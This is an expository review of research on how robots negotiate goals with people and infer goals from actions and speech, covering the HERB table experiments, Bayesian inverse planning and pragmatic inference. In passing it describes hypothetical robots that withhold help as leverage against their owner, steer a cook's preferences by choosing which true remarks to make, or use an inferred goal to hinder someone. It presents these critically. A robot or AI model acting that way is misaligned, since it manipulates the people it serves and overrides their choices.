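Chu-Carroll and Carberry call this kind of exchange collaborative negotiation, and distinguish it from both argument and bargaining. Collaborative partners look for the plan that best satisfies the interests of the group. They change their minds when given convincing reasons rather than trying to win, and they don't mislead each other or hold information back for later use. In a wage negotiation, each side tries to get the most for itself, so a union would be foolish to begin by revealing the lowest offer it would accept.

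The program's method depends on that assumption. It compares the evidence for and against a belief, which helps settle whether the belief is true. But if the cook prefers soup and the robot is aiming at salad, neither has to be mistaken about anything. The cook could accept every fact the robot listed about the two meals and still want soup. The 1994 version of the model also covers proposed actions, but it still describes a consultant helping someone with a plan that person will carry out. In the later papers, the consultant also works towards the other person's goal.

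Discussion can reduce a disagreement over the goal. A person who wants soup may lose interest when she hears that it will take two hours. Any remaining disagreement has to be settled by a compromise, such as soup today and salad tomorrow, or by somebody with the authority to decide.

In the most natural conversation in the 1998 paper, a travel agent and a customer disagree about which airline to book for two travellers. The agent suggests American and, when the customer asks why, explains that there is trouble with USAir's seat maps. The customer says she doubts that the travellers care about seats. The agent asks whether she is sure. She says that a manager recommended the USAir flight, and the agent says "Okay". The agent knows more about the seats, but the customer is speaking for the travellers, and her view of what matters to them decides the question.

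### Who has the last word?

The collaborative problem-solving model allows anything from one partner giving all the orders, which researchers at the time called the "master-slave" arrangement, to mixed initiative, in which both shape the plan. Blaylock complained that most earlier work on recognising intentions in dialogue dealt only with the master-slave arrangement. The SharedPlans theory was an attempt to move away from that arrangement. But according to Chu-Carroll and Carberry, a later version has agents avoid conflicting intentions without giving them a way to resolve the conflicts.

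Taking the initiative is different from having the authority to decide. A robot could make every suggestion about dinner while the person kept the right to reject each one. It could also wait for orders but refuse to use the last of the tomatoes. An engineer who calls a robot "mixed-initiative" has told us that it can make proposals, but not what happens when the person says no.

Authority can also vary with the subject. Chu-Carroll and Carberry's course adviser has more authority than the student on degree requirements, is less certain about professors' sabbaticals, and assumes the student knows best what she likes. In a kitchen, the robot's count of the tomatoes should normally outweigh the cook's guess, but the robot should accept her opinion of roasted tomatoes over anything it has read about them. Dividing authority this way would leave few disputes over the goal itself, because in most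 homes the choice of dinner is up to the cook.

### Should a robot negotiate at all?

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) argue that a machine teammate must be able to negotiate over goals. They describe a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work together, in which people typically relax some of their own short-term goals in favor of the team's. The partners have to keep renewing this agreement, and they may need to revise the goal when the situation changes. A machine can take part in that revision only if it can tell the others its current and potential goals. Traditional planning software takes in a set of goals and produces a supposedly complete plan. Klein and colleagues argue that a machine that cannot represent, reason about or modify its goals will get in the way of coordination.

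The case against robots bargaining with people is that a robot has nothing to lose. When two friends negotiate over dinner, each has a claim to be considered because one of them will be disappointed. If a cook overrules her robot, the robot doesn't miss out on a meal it wanted. On this view, the robot should give its advice or, in a serious case, refuse to help, but it should not withhold help to win a concession. A robot that would chop the onions only if the cook agreed to use less salt would be using its help as leverage against its owner.

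The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Klein and colleagues mostly need the machine to provide information, and a robot that says "The tomatoes have gone off, so we could make onion soup" has done so without bargaining. Two of their other challenges also limit how far the machine may press its view. People must be able to direct it, and it must conform to its operators' needs instead of making them adapt. Klein and colleagues add that no machine that existed or was in prospect in 2004 could enter fully into the compact that people make with each other, and they compare a future machine teammate to a young child or a novice.

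The argument that a robot has no stake is weakest when the robot is acting for someone else. If one of the guests has told it that he cannot have salt, he has a real need, and the cook should not be able to dismiss it as the robot's preference. But she is then negotiating with the guest, and the robot ought to make that clear by saying "Tom asked me to leave out the salt" rather than "Less salt would be better," which sounds like the robot's own opinion. She can then weigh Tom's request or call him.

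### Refusing, and saying why

Even an obedient robot will sometimes have to refuse. Klein and colleagues want a machine to be able to signal when it can't or won't take part fully. The robot should also give its reason, because a bare "No" would be as hard to interpret as a bare "OK". If it says the tomatoes have rotted, its user can check them, and if it says a guest cannot have salt, the user can change the recipe.

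A robot's refusal is milder than negotiation as long as the person can go ahead without the robot, for example by salting the soup herself. But when they carry a table together, either one can stop the work by resisting. This makes carrying a good test of what people do when a robot will not go along with them.

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, studied disagreement between a person and HERB, a mobile robot with arms. The two have to take a table out of a room, with either one facing the door. HERB does better facing the door, because its forward sensor can then detect the way out. Nikolaidis and colleagues call the two arrangements "goals", but both get the table out of the room, so the disagreement is over the means. It persists because the person does not know that HERB does better facing the door.

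HERB has to estimate how willing its partner is to adapt. It represents this as α, the probability that the person will switch to the robot's direction after seeing which way it is turning the table. α is 0 for someone who never switches and 1 for someone who always does, and HERB considers five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose all five start out equally likely and the person then insists on her own way. Leaving aside a small allowance for random actions, HERB multiplies each value's probability by 1 − α and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If she insists again, the probability that she will never switch rises to about 0.53. HERB keeps turning the table its own way until the probability that she will not adapt is high enough, and then it switches to hers.

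Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. They excluded anyone who preferred the robot's way from the start. One group worked with the adaptive HERB, a second with a version that never gave in, and a third with one that had learnt the person's preference by swapping roles, a method called cross-training. In the adaptive group 57% of people changed to the robot's way, against 26% after cross-training. Everybody changed with the stubborn robot, since there was no other way to finish, but people rated it less trustworthy than the adaptive one. A fifth of them described its behaviour in terms such as "poorly designed". Satisfaction with the teamwork did not differ significantly between the stubborn and adaptive robots.

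A robot that gives in may also teach people to keep insisting. In a follow-up with 43 people who repeated the task, those who had stood firm came to trust HERB more, but only 13% of them changed to its way in the second part. In another follow-up, 58 people carried the table and then met HERB in a corridor, where each had to pick a side to pass on. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% insisted again in the corridor. One explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." A robot that yields to firm partners may keep their trust but lose its chance to tell them about the door.

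### What a sentence can do

HERB could not explain itself in those experiments. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues let it speak in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2018 study of 151 people using the same table. When HERB was silent, 60% of people adopted its way of doing the task. When it could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% did, but the difference from silence was not statistically significant. When it could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone did.

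In both speaking groups, HERB chose when to speak, and people who gave way at once never heard it speak. It decided using a scoring rule that gave 20 points for getting its own way and 15 for the person's way, and reduced the reward by a tenth with each step of delay. Under that rule, two more steps of deadlock are worthwhile if the person is then certain to give way, because the 20 points are still worth 16.2. After three steps they are worth 14.6, less than the 15 HERB would have got by giving in at once.

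People who heard the command trusted HERB about as much as those who worked with the silent version. They reacted less well to HERB's claim to know best. "He thinks that he knows better than me," one participant wrote. Nikolaidis and colleagues then tried two other sentences, each on 52 people. Without the "I think", 90% adapted, which was not significantly more than the 79% who adapted with it. When HERB said "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera", 94% adapted, which was a significant increase.

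For a robot that has to refuse, this favours giving a specific reason over claiming to know best. It is weaker evidence about whether people want reasons, because the command contained none and everyone followed it. Some participants supplied their own, guessing that the robot wanted to see the doorway. Participants also had little at stake. They were earning fifty cents for clicking buttons, and had preferred their own way partly because the experimenters started the table at an angle that made that way look closer. People who care more about what they want may be harder to redirect.

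### Negotiating by force

People carrying an object together often settle where to take it by pushing and pulling. Rysbek, Oh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Robots Taking Initiative in Collaborative Object Manipulation*. Sixteen people, in 24 different pairs, carried a tray with force sensors in its handles to one of three places about 2.4 metres away. Before each trial, the experimenters privately gave each person a "hard" goal, which they had to reach, a "soft" goal, which they could give up if their partner objected, or no goal. Nobody could speak, gesture or make eye contact. Unlike HERB's partners, these people could disagree about the destination itself.

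The main measure was the power each person put into the tray, which is the force *F* on the handle times the handle's speed *v* times the cosine of the angle between them:

*P* = |*F*| |*v*| cos θ

Power is positive when someone pushes with the motion and negative when they resist it. Rysbek and colleagues considered the negotiation over once the tray was heading to within 20 centimetres of its final destination and stayed on that course.

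Pairs settled fastest when both partners knew the destination, but those trials were return trips to the starting point, so they were also easier in other ways. Pairs who had the same goal without knowing it took longer, because they first had to discover that they agreed. When one partner's hard goal conflicted with the other's soft goal, pairs took longer to settle than when they agreed and at least one partner had a hard goal. Rysbek and colleagues left out conflicts between two hard goals, since neither person would have been allowed to give way.

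When one person had no goal, pairs took significantly longer to settle if the other's goal was soft than if it was hard. No robot took part in the experiment, but the result suggests a drawback to building one with no preferences. If the cook only slightly prefers to put the table by the window, and the robot neither resists nor leads, they may be slow to settle on a spot.

Force can show which way someone wants to go and how much they mind, but not why. HERB's partners would not have learned about the camera from force alone.

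In *A Novel Decision-Making Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sobhani (2023) tested a robot that simulates its partner's next choice and adjusts its own to avoid a conflict. The robot and its human partner built letters and numbers from seven wooden blocks, picking them up one at a time. The robot did significantly better with this "negotiation layer" than without it, and Sobhani found no significant difference between the full system and a robot whose choices were made by a hidden person. The partners already knew which character they were building, so they could only conflict over who would take which block. The robot could prevent those conflicts by predicting its partner's choice and adjusting its own. If the partners had wanted to build different characters, the robot would still have had to decide what to do about the disagreement it predicted.

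### When does her agreement count?

If the robot proposes salad and the cook says "All right", they have a joint goal by the rules of dialogue, but whether she has really accepted it depends on how the robot got her to agree. In the table experiment, a single sentence persuaded all the participants, none of whom could check whether HERB knew a better way. A false sentence about a camera might have worked just as well. Nikolaidis and colleagues also mention a study in which people followed an emergency guide robot during a simulated fire alarm, including some who had watched it navigate badly minutes earlier.

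Collaborative negotiation already requires honesty, but honesty alone doesn't stop a robot from steering a person's preferences. The course adviser is honest and still chooses its arguments by predicting which will change the student's mind. That is a sensible way to save her time when the question is whether Dr. Smith is on sabbatical, because she is better off with the right answer however she reaches it. When the question is what she would like for dinner, there may be no right answer apart from her own preference, and a robot that picks the true remark most likely to change it is steering her. For example, it could mention that soup takes two hours and leave out that she has the whole afternoon free.

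A more persuasive robot therefore needs stricter rules for discussing goals than for discussing facts. It should say whose aim it is promoting, give her the considerations on both sides, and accept a "no" without trying to persuade her another way. It should also be as open to her reasons as it expects her to be to its own. If nothing she could say would make it give up on salad, it is not negotiating, however politely it asks. Even under these rules, she may agree to salad after a fair discussion, enjoy it, and never learn that the robot could have talked her into soup just as easily. Although her enjoyment shows that salad was a good choice, it is poor evidence that she made that choice herself.

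## How can a robot infer a goal from what a person does?

A robot can often work out what a person is making without asking her, because most of what she does serves her goal. If she fills a large pot and puts it on the stove, she is probably going to boil something. Computer scientists use the term "plan recognition" for inferring an agent's goal and plan from some of its actions. A helpful robot needs the goal first, since it can put a colander in the sink for pasta without knowing the rest of the recipe.

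### Early plan recognition

One of the first projects began by studying people. Schmidt and colleagues, whose 1978 work Blaylock reviews, described a man's actions to subjects in order, stopping at certain points to ask what he was trying to do. The subjects answered in terms of his beliefs and intentions. Even when the actions fitted several plans, the subjects offered only one, and they left it vague where they lacked details, as in "John is getting something to eat." When a later action contradicted their guess, they replaced it with another.

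Schmidt and colleagues then built a program, BELIEVER, to imitate this. It matched each new action against a graph of expected actions, in which one action makes the next possible. If an action contradicted the current explanation, BELIEVER was supposed to generate possible revisions and select one. The researchers never implemented the selection step, which a robot would need most.

Starting in 1986, Kautz treated plan recognition as a problem in logic. His method uses a hierarchy that records which actions are steps in which activities, and which activities people pursue for their own sake. It assumes the hierarchy is complete and deduces which of those activities could explain everything the observer has seen. In the kitchen, washed tomatoes would give "soup or pasta or salad", and a full pot might narrow that to "soup or pasta". The method cannot choose between the remaining explanations,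 and its running time grows exponentially with the number of observations. Lesh later built a much faster system that could search up to 500,000 goals, though many were combinations of simpler ones.

Later methods attach a probability to each possible goal instead of only listing the possibilities, so that a robot can choose how to help before the meal is finished. If soup and pasta both fit what the robot has seen, but pasta is nine times as likely, it should fetch the colander.

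### Planning in reverse

A planner starts with a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks, for each goal on the list, how likely a person with that goal would be to act this way. Bayes' rule then combines the answer with what the robot believed beforehand:

*P*(goal | actions, situation) ∝ *P*(actions | goal, situation) × *P*(goal | situation)

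The last term is the prior, the robot's belief over goals before it sees her act. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of her actions if she had that goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot multiplies the two terms for each goal and then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives its new belief over goals.

To calculate a likelihood, the robot needs a model of how people choose what to do. If it assumed that people always take the best available action, a single wasted step could rule out the person's real goal. Most researchers assume noisy rationality instead, which means that people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goal. The standard formula is:

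*P*(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

Here the state is the current situation, including where everything is. To find the value of an action, the robot assumes that the person takes it and then continues to the goal as efficiently as possible. The less time or effort this takes in total, the higher the value. The robot does this for every action she could take and rescales the results to add up to 1.

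The number β sets how reliably she picks the better action. Suppose she wants pasta, and fetching a pot is worth one point more than fetching a salad bowl. If β is 0, the model predicts that she is equally likely to do either. If β is 1, she is about 2.7 times as likely to fetch the pot, and if β is 5, about 148 times. As β rises further, she almost always takes the best action.

The value of β therefore determines how much the robot learns from each of her actions. One odd movement can make the robot abandon the right goal if β is high, while a robot with a low β may still be undecided when she drains the spaghetti. β also has to account for everything the model leaves out. If she walks to the window to see whether her guests have arrived, a robot that models only cooking has to treat the walk as noise.

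### Soup, pasta or salad?

The numbers in this kitchen example are invented. After the person washes her tomatoes, the robot assigns her possible goals probabilities of 0.4 for soup, 0.4 for pasta and 0.2 for salad. She then fills a pot with water. The robot estimates that she would do this next with probability 0.4 if she were making soup, 0.6 if pasta and 0.05 if salad. These likelihoods need not add up to 1, because each assumes a different goal.

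Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.16, 0.24 and 0.01, which add up to 0.41. The robot divides each by 0.41 to get its new belief. When she takes a packet of spaghetti from the cupboard, the robot repeats the calculation, using its new belief as the prior.

| | Soup | Pasta | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of filling a pot | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
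| Belief after the pot | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood of taking spaghetti | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Belief after the spaghetti | 0.03 | 0.97 | below 0.01 |

The pot nearly rules out salad but hardly helps distinguish soup from pasta, because people boil water for both. The spaghetti does distinguish them, because someone making pasta is 25 times as likely to take it as someone making soup is. The probability of soup is still nearly 3%, because some people put broken spaghetti in soup.

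The robot's conclusion also depends on its prior. If it had seen her eat pasta the night before, it might have started with 0.75 for soup, 0.05 for pasta and 0.2 for salad. The same two actions would then have raised pasta to only about 0.71. The robot must also divide all its probability among the meals on its list, so if she is really boiling eggs, which aren't on the list, it can only become more confident of a wrong meal.

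### Where the likelihoods come from

An engineer could write the likelihoods by hand for three meals, but not for every dish and every state of the cupboards. *Plan Recognition as Planning*, published in 2009, proposed using ordinary planning software instead. The robot needs a description of what each action requires and changes, and the planner finds the plans. In that version, the robot kept a goal as a candidate only if some optimal plan for it contained all the observed actions. If a person took one unnecessary step, the robot could therefore rule out every goal, including her actual one.

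A year later Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this test with a probability. For each goal, their method runs a planner twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other finds the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the cost of the plan with the observations minus the cost of the plan without them, the likelihood is:

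*P*(observations | goal) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × Δ))

When the two plans have the same cost, Δ is 0 and the likelihood is one half. The likelihood rises towards 1 when the goal would be hard to reach without the person's actions, and falls towards 0 when those actions were a detour. This is one reason why filling a pot with water should favour pasta over soup. Filling the pot is an efficient first step towards either, but a cook can start a soup from a carton of stock, while pasta is hard to make without a pot of water.

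Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the method with an agent that wanders across an 11 by 11 grid towards one of six possible goals, A to F. A horizontal or vertical step has length 1 and a diagonal step has length √2. The path is not a shortest route to any of the six goals, so the 2009 test would have rejected them all. After six steps, the shortest route to A that includes those steps has length about 11.2, while the shortest that does not has length about 8.1. For C, the difference is only about 0.8. If we set β to 1, the likelihood of the observed steps is about 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so C is more than seven times as probable as A if the two were equally probable at the start. By step 11 the agent has turned towards E, its real goal, and E is the only likely goal left.

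The method is simple because it considers only the best plan that includes an action and the best plan that doesn't, but this can make its probabilities inaccurate. Suppose a person has four equally good ways to make a salad, and only one begins with washing lettuce. If she is equally likely to use any of them, the probability that she washes lettuce first is one in four. The formula gives one in two, because the best plan that includes the washing is only as good as the best plan that doesn't, and it ignores the other two plans.

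One of the six test domains was a kitchen, in which the program had to infer whether someone was preparing breakfast, lunch or dinner. It could observe only the person taking one of 32 objects or using one of four appliances, and had to infer activities such as making toast. Given a tenth of the actions in a hidden plan, it ranked the correct meal first, or tied for first, in 88% of problems. Given half the actions, it did so in every problem, though ties remained common. With a fast planner that accepts imperfect plans, this took under two seconds per problem. The plans were deliberately inefficient, but a computer generated them, so the test did not include the interruptions and changes of mind of a real cook. The method also assumes that actions always have their intended effects, and that the person and the observer both know the starting conditions.

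### Do people infer goals this way?

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested inverse planning as a theory of human judgement. They showed people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. In the first experiment, 16 people saw mazes with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

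Each maze had a wall in the middle, and in some mazes the wall had a gap. When the dot went around a solid wall, people thought goals A and B were about equally likely, since the shortest way to either was around. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went around the wall, they thought B was much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The dot moved the same way in both cases, so people were taking into account a route it had not used, as an inverse planner does.

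Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with three versions of inverse planning. The first assumed a single fixed goal, the second let the goal change along the way, and the third allowed for a stop on the way to the final goal. They also tried a much simpler rule, which used only the dot's latest move and took its goal to be whatever lay in that direction.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw a dot make one or more journeys and predicted which route it would take from a new starting place. These are the correlations between each model and people's answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

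| Model | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best planner in the first experiment. On most paths the dot's goal was clear, and all the models agreed. The rule failed where the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier ones were not. If the dot had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, people remembered this and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule gave them about equal probability. A kitchen robot will often face this problem, since reaching for the salt is consistent with almost any dish.

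No single model did best in all three experiments, so the results support inverse planning in general more than any one account of goals. Baker and colleagues point out that an infinite number of goals can explain any behaviour, because an observer can always add another stop to account for a bend in the path. In the third experiment, people inferred a stop when the detour was long, and became surer when the dot passed through the same place from different starting points. The model's inferences were similar because it gave complicated goals a lower prior, so a complicated goal came out ahead only when there was good evidence for it. Similarly, a cook who passes the fridge once on her way to the stove may just be wandering, but if she goes to the fridge first from wherever she is standing, she wants something in it.

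The dots were animations and had no goals, so the experiments measured how people judge goals, not whether they judge correctly. The finding is still useful for robots, because a person is more likely to understand a robot's guesses, including the wrong ones, if the robot infers goals roughly as people do.

### Acting on a guess

Knowing the goal early is useful only if it improves the team's performance. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) tested this in an online game. A person and a simulated robot had to visit five or six circles as quickly as possible. Either of them could complete some circles alone, but others needed both to be there together. They could not exchange messages. When the person clicked on a circle, her figure travelled towards it.

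Everyone played with three robots. The fixed robot planned at the start and changed its plan only when the plan became impossible to follow. The reactive robot planned again each time the person reached a circle. The predictive robot planned again while she was still on her way. For half the participants, the predictive robot was told which circle she had clicked. For the other half, it had to infer the circle from her movement using Bayes' rule and noisy rationality, with a higher likelihood for movements that brought her closer to a goal. Liu and colleagues made her figure travel in a curve, because on a straight path the robot would have guessed right almost immediately. On the curved path, its best guess was wrong about 27% of the time.

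They recruited 234 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and analysed results from 196, each of whom played 45 rounds. On average, the reactive robot finished a round about half a second faster than the fixed one. The robot that inferred the goal saved almost another half a second, and the one that was told the goal saved about 0.7 seconds. These gains are small, but the rounds were short and were timed only while the figures were moving.

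The partners sometimes wasted effort by both going for the same circle on the screen. Liu and colleagues found that this happened in 18.1% of cases with the fixed robot, 14.6% with the reactive one, 8.6% with the one that inferred the goal, and 1.5% with the one that was told the goal.

People rated the robots on a seven-point scale for trust, fluency, capability and how well each robot perceived their goals. The reactive robot scored 0.72 points higher than the fixed one. Compared with the reactive robot, the inferring robot scored 0.91 points higher, despite its mistakes, and the robot that was told the goal scored 1.44 points higher. People's preference for the predictive robots grew as they played.

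A robot can evidently guess wrong more than a quarter of the time and still be a better partner than one that waits. But mistakes were easy to correct in this game. A robot that headed for the wrong circle could turn round as soon as it saw the person's path bend, whereas a robot that has put spaghetti in the soup cannot easily take it out. Participants also chose only a destination and the software moved their figures, so the movements contained none of the hesitation of real ones. Liu and colleagues expect inference to help less where people have scheduled the work in advance, as in some factories, and cite evidence that people there prefer the robot to take the lead.

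### People who plan badly

Noisy rationality assumes that a person who makes a mistake knows the best action but, with some probability, does something else. Many real mistakes, however, happen because the person did not think far enough ahead. A cook might pour away all the pasta water and then remember that her sauce needed a cupful. She carried out her plan exactly, but the plan was bad. A robot that assumes people plan well and err only in carrying out their plans may conclude that she never wanted the sauce.

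*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as imperfect in how they plan rather than in how they act. The simulated person searches for a plan until she has considered a limited number of possible situations. The limit is random, and she is most likely to think a moderate distance ahead. Her search is also slightly random, so she does not always explore the most promising option first. She then follows the partial plan she has found, and plans again when she reaches its end or when something unexpected happens.

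The robot cannot see any of this, so it keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with the plan she might be following. Whenever she acts, it extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted her action. It drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely and can bring back a goal it dropped too early. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this method Sequential Inverse Plan Search. Because the person plans only a few steps at a time, the robot doesn't have to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance, which saves a lot of computation.

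In one example, an agent in a maze wants one of three coloured gems behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys first, so it can never reach the gem. The robot still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a person looking only a few steps ahead would make the same mistake. Ramírez and Geffner's method cannot infer this, because it assumes that the goal is always still achievable.

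In another case the agent sets off, realises that it needs a second key and turns back. When it turned, people watching revised their judgements about its goal, and the new method's estimates changed too. A method based on noisy actions kept favouring the wrong gem because it treated turning back as another random step. Over ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, the new method's estimates correlated with the average human judgement at 0.89, against 0.51 for the older method. Those judgements came from a pilot study of only eight people.

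The accuracy results are mixed. Three-quarters of the way through each path, the new method ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases, while a standard version of the older method did no better than chance, largely because it could not finish its calculations in so large a maze. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the older method an unfair advantage by letting it see the agent's whole path while preparing, it reached 80%. In the smallest test, with a taxi picking up a passenger, the standard older method did better than the new one late in the journey. The case for the new method is therefore strongest where there is too much to calculate in advance, or where people fail in ways that random slips would not explain.

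Most of the test paths came from simulated agents built on the same assumptions as the method, which favors the method. Five people also played, with 30 paths each. When they were three-quarters done, the method ranked their actual goal first in 79% of cases in the gem maze and 73% in a game of spelling words with blocks. This is encouraging for a model that was not fitted to them, but a robot using it would still be wrong about one time in four, even that late in the task.

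### Goals that nobody listed

All these methods start with a finite list of possible goals, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify as an important limitation. A cook may be making any of thousands of dishes, or inventing one. The robot cannot plan for them all, and if it plans only for the most common ones, it will sometimes leave out the dish the cook is making.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes how a robot can list possible goals while it watches someone act. The robot proposes goals based on what it sees, then filters them using Bayesian inverse planning. The example is again spelling with lettered blocks. When someone places the *i* on the *n*, the program proposes "pink". When the *t* then goes on the *p*, "pink" no longer fits well, and the program needs other candidates. The method still uses the noisy-rationality formula to judge how well each goal explains the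 actions, and it assumes people have limited time to plan.

This method is closer than Kautz's exhaustive deduction to what Schmidt's subjects did in 1978. They made a guess based on the actions they saw and revised it when it stopped fitting. In a kitchen, the robot might see the spaghetti and guess carbonara, then check whether a person making carbonara would have washed tomatoes first. A language model trained on many recipes could supply such guesses, but the robot would still need to check them, because a familiar dish may be a poor explanation of what this cook has done. The method can also fail before the check, because filtering guesses cannot recover a goal that nothing on the counter led the robot to consider.

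### What the inferred goal leaves out

A goal amounts to a reward function with only two scores, one for met and one for not met. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same reasoning to infer richer reward functions from behaviour, but it has many more possibilities to compare. With three meals on its list, the robot has three goals to plan for. To infer how much the person cares about taste, speed and a tidy kitchen, with ten possible levels for each, it has to compare a thousand reward functions. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods solve the whole planning problem again for each reward function.

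Her actions may not be enough to distinguish between those thousand. A cook might take the spaghetti whether she would wait an hour for a better sauce or wants to eat at once. The formula for noisy rationality adds another ambiguity because it multiplies β by the value of the action, so doubling all the values and halving β gives exactly the same predictions. The robot therefore cannot distinguish, from her behaviour alone, a careless cook who values dinner highly from a careful one who values it half as much.

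For many jobs the robot can do without the reward function, since it can fetch the colander without knowing how she feels about sauce. It needs the function when it has to choose for her. If the spaghetti is stale, the robot can't tell from the goal of pasta whether she would rather have rice now or send someone to the shop.

A robot can correctly infer what a person wants without sharing that goal. An agent that sets out to hinder someone has to know their goal, just as a helper does. For example, a robot that is 97% sure a person wants to make pasta could use that belief to hide the colander. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) uses inverse planning to model how people judge whether one agent is helping another up a hill or getting in its way.

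A robot can also try to help without being a partner. In the game with the circles, the person and the robot had the same overall objective from the start, and the robot inferred only where the person was going next. In the kitchen, a robot that silently guesses that the goal is pasta does not yet have a joint goal with the person, because that requires mutual belief.

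## How can a robot infer a goal from what a person says?

An instruction is evidence about a person's goal, but it usually isn't the goal itself. Suppose the cook asks her robot, "Can you reach the pot?" Taken literally, the question is about the robot's reach, and "Yes" would answer it, but she almost certainly wants the pot. Once the robot has worked that out, it knows what she wants it to do next, but not what she plans to make, which could be soup or pasta.

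If a person says "I want something quick", she describes her goal without naming it. The robot can rule out a two-hour soup, but she could still mean salad or pasta. If she says "Turn on the oven", she names a step without saying what it is for. The robot can obey without knowing her goal as long as nothing goes wrong. But if the oven is broken, a robot that knows only the instruction can do little more than report the fault, while one that has inferred that she wants to roast the tomatoes can suggest frying them.

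### Why did she choose these words?

When a cook asks a robot "Can you reach the pot?", she is making an indirect request, which is a request phrased as a question. According to *A Review of Verbal and Non-Verbal Human-Robot Interactive Communication* (2014), researchers usually analyse such remarks with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which describe how cooperative people talk. One maxim is that they say what is relevant. The cook can see how long the robot's arm is, so a literal answer wouldn't help her, and a listener looks for a response that would. But if she is rearranging the shelves, she may really want to know how far the arm reaches.

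In pragmatic inference, the listener asks why a speaker with a given goal would choose these words in this situation. A robot can do this with the same calculation as in inverse planning, using the likelihood of the words instead of the likelihood of the actions.

Suppose the robot again starts with probabilities of 0.4 for soup, 0.4 for pasta and 0.2 for salad. It estimates that the cook would say "I want something quick" with probability 0.05 if she were making soup, 0.2 if pasta and 0.4 if salad (these numbers are also invented). Multiplying and rescaling gives 0.11 for soup and 0.44 each for pasta and salad. If she then fills a pot with water, the likelihoods from the earlier example raise pasta to 0.80, compared with 0.59 from the pot alone. Pasta is more likely given both clues than given either one because her remark makes soup less likely and the pot makes salad less likely.

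### How much should the robot read into a remark?

A person's request can reveal their general preferences as well as their immediate goal. If a traveller says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", an assistant that simply follows instructions books that flight. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) points out that she may also prefer JetBlue in general, and knowing this would help the assistant choose her next flight. The paper's model infers such preferences directly from the words. In a flight-booking task, it predicted the best choice in new situations more accurately than earlier methods, which turned the words into an action and then inferred preferences from the action. Those methods lose information because "the JetBlue flight" and "the cheapest flight" can refer to the same flight but suggest different preferences.

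The robot can also read too much into a remark. A cook who says "Use the small pot" may only mean that the big one is dirty tonight. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) models this error as a misjudgment of how far ahead the speaker is thinking. A listener that assumed she was giving longer-term guidance than she intended did worse than one that took her literally. The paper proposes that the listener instead infer how far ahead she is thinking, along with her preferences.

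Whether a pragmatic reading helps also depends on the kind of remark. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) compared literal and pragmatic readings of 2,772 messages that people wrote in an experiment. The pragmatic reading raised the listener's expected reward in future situations by 0.42 points on average for the 1,203 instructions, but slightly lowered it for descriptions of what was valuable. An instruction leaves out the speaker's reasons, so the listener can gain by inferring them, while a description already gives some of them. A robot therefore has more to gain by looking for a reason behind "Use the small pot" than by looking for a hidden meaning in "I want something quick".

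### An early robot that listened and watched

*Combining Goal Inference and Natural-Language Dialogue for Human-Robot Joint Action* (Foster, Giuliani and colleagues, 2008) describes how to combine, in one machine, the reasoning of two robots from a European project. Both robots helped people assemble toys. One inferred the person's goal from gestures and actions but could produce only stock phrases, while the other could hold a conversation but could not infer goals from actions.

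In an example from Foster and colleagues, a person and a robot are building a model railway signal with two parts, called a "snowman" and a "flower". The robot assumes they are working on the snowman. When the person picks up a medium slat, the goal-inference component detects that the piece doesn't fit, and the robot says, "We don't need a medium slat for the snowman." The person answers that he wants to build the flower now. The robot updates the goal, works out that he will need a nut from its side of the table, and holds it out to him. Without the dialogue component, the robot could only have treated his action as a mistake. The example describes how the researchers intended the combined system to work, as they were still building it and had not tested it with users.

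### CLIPS: working back from words to a plan

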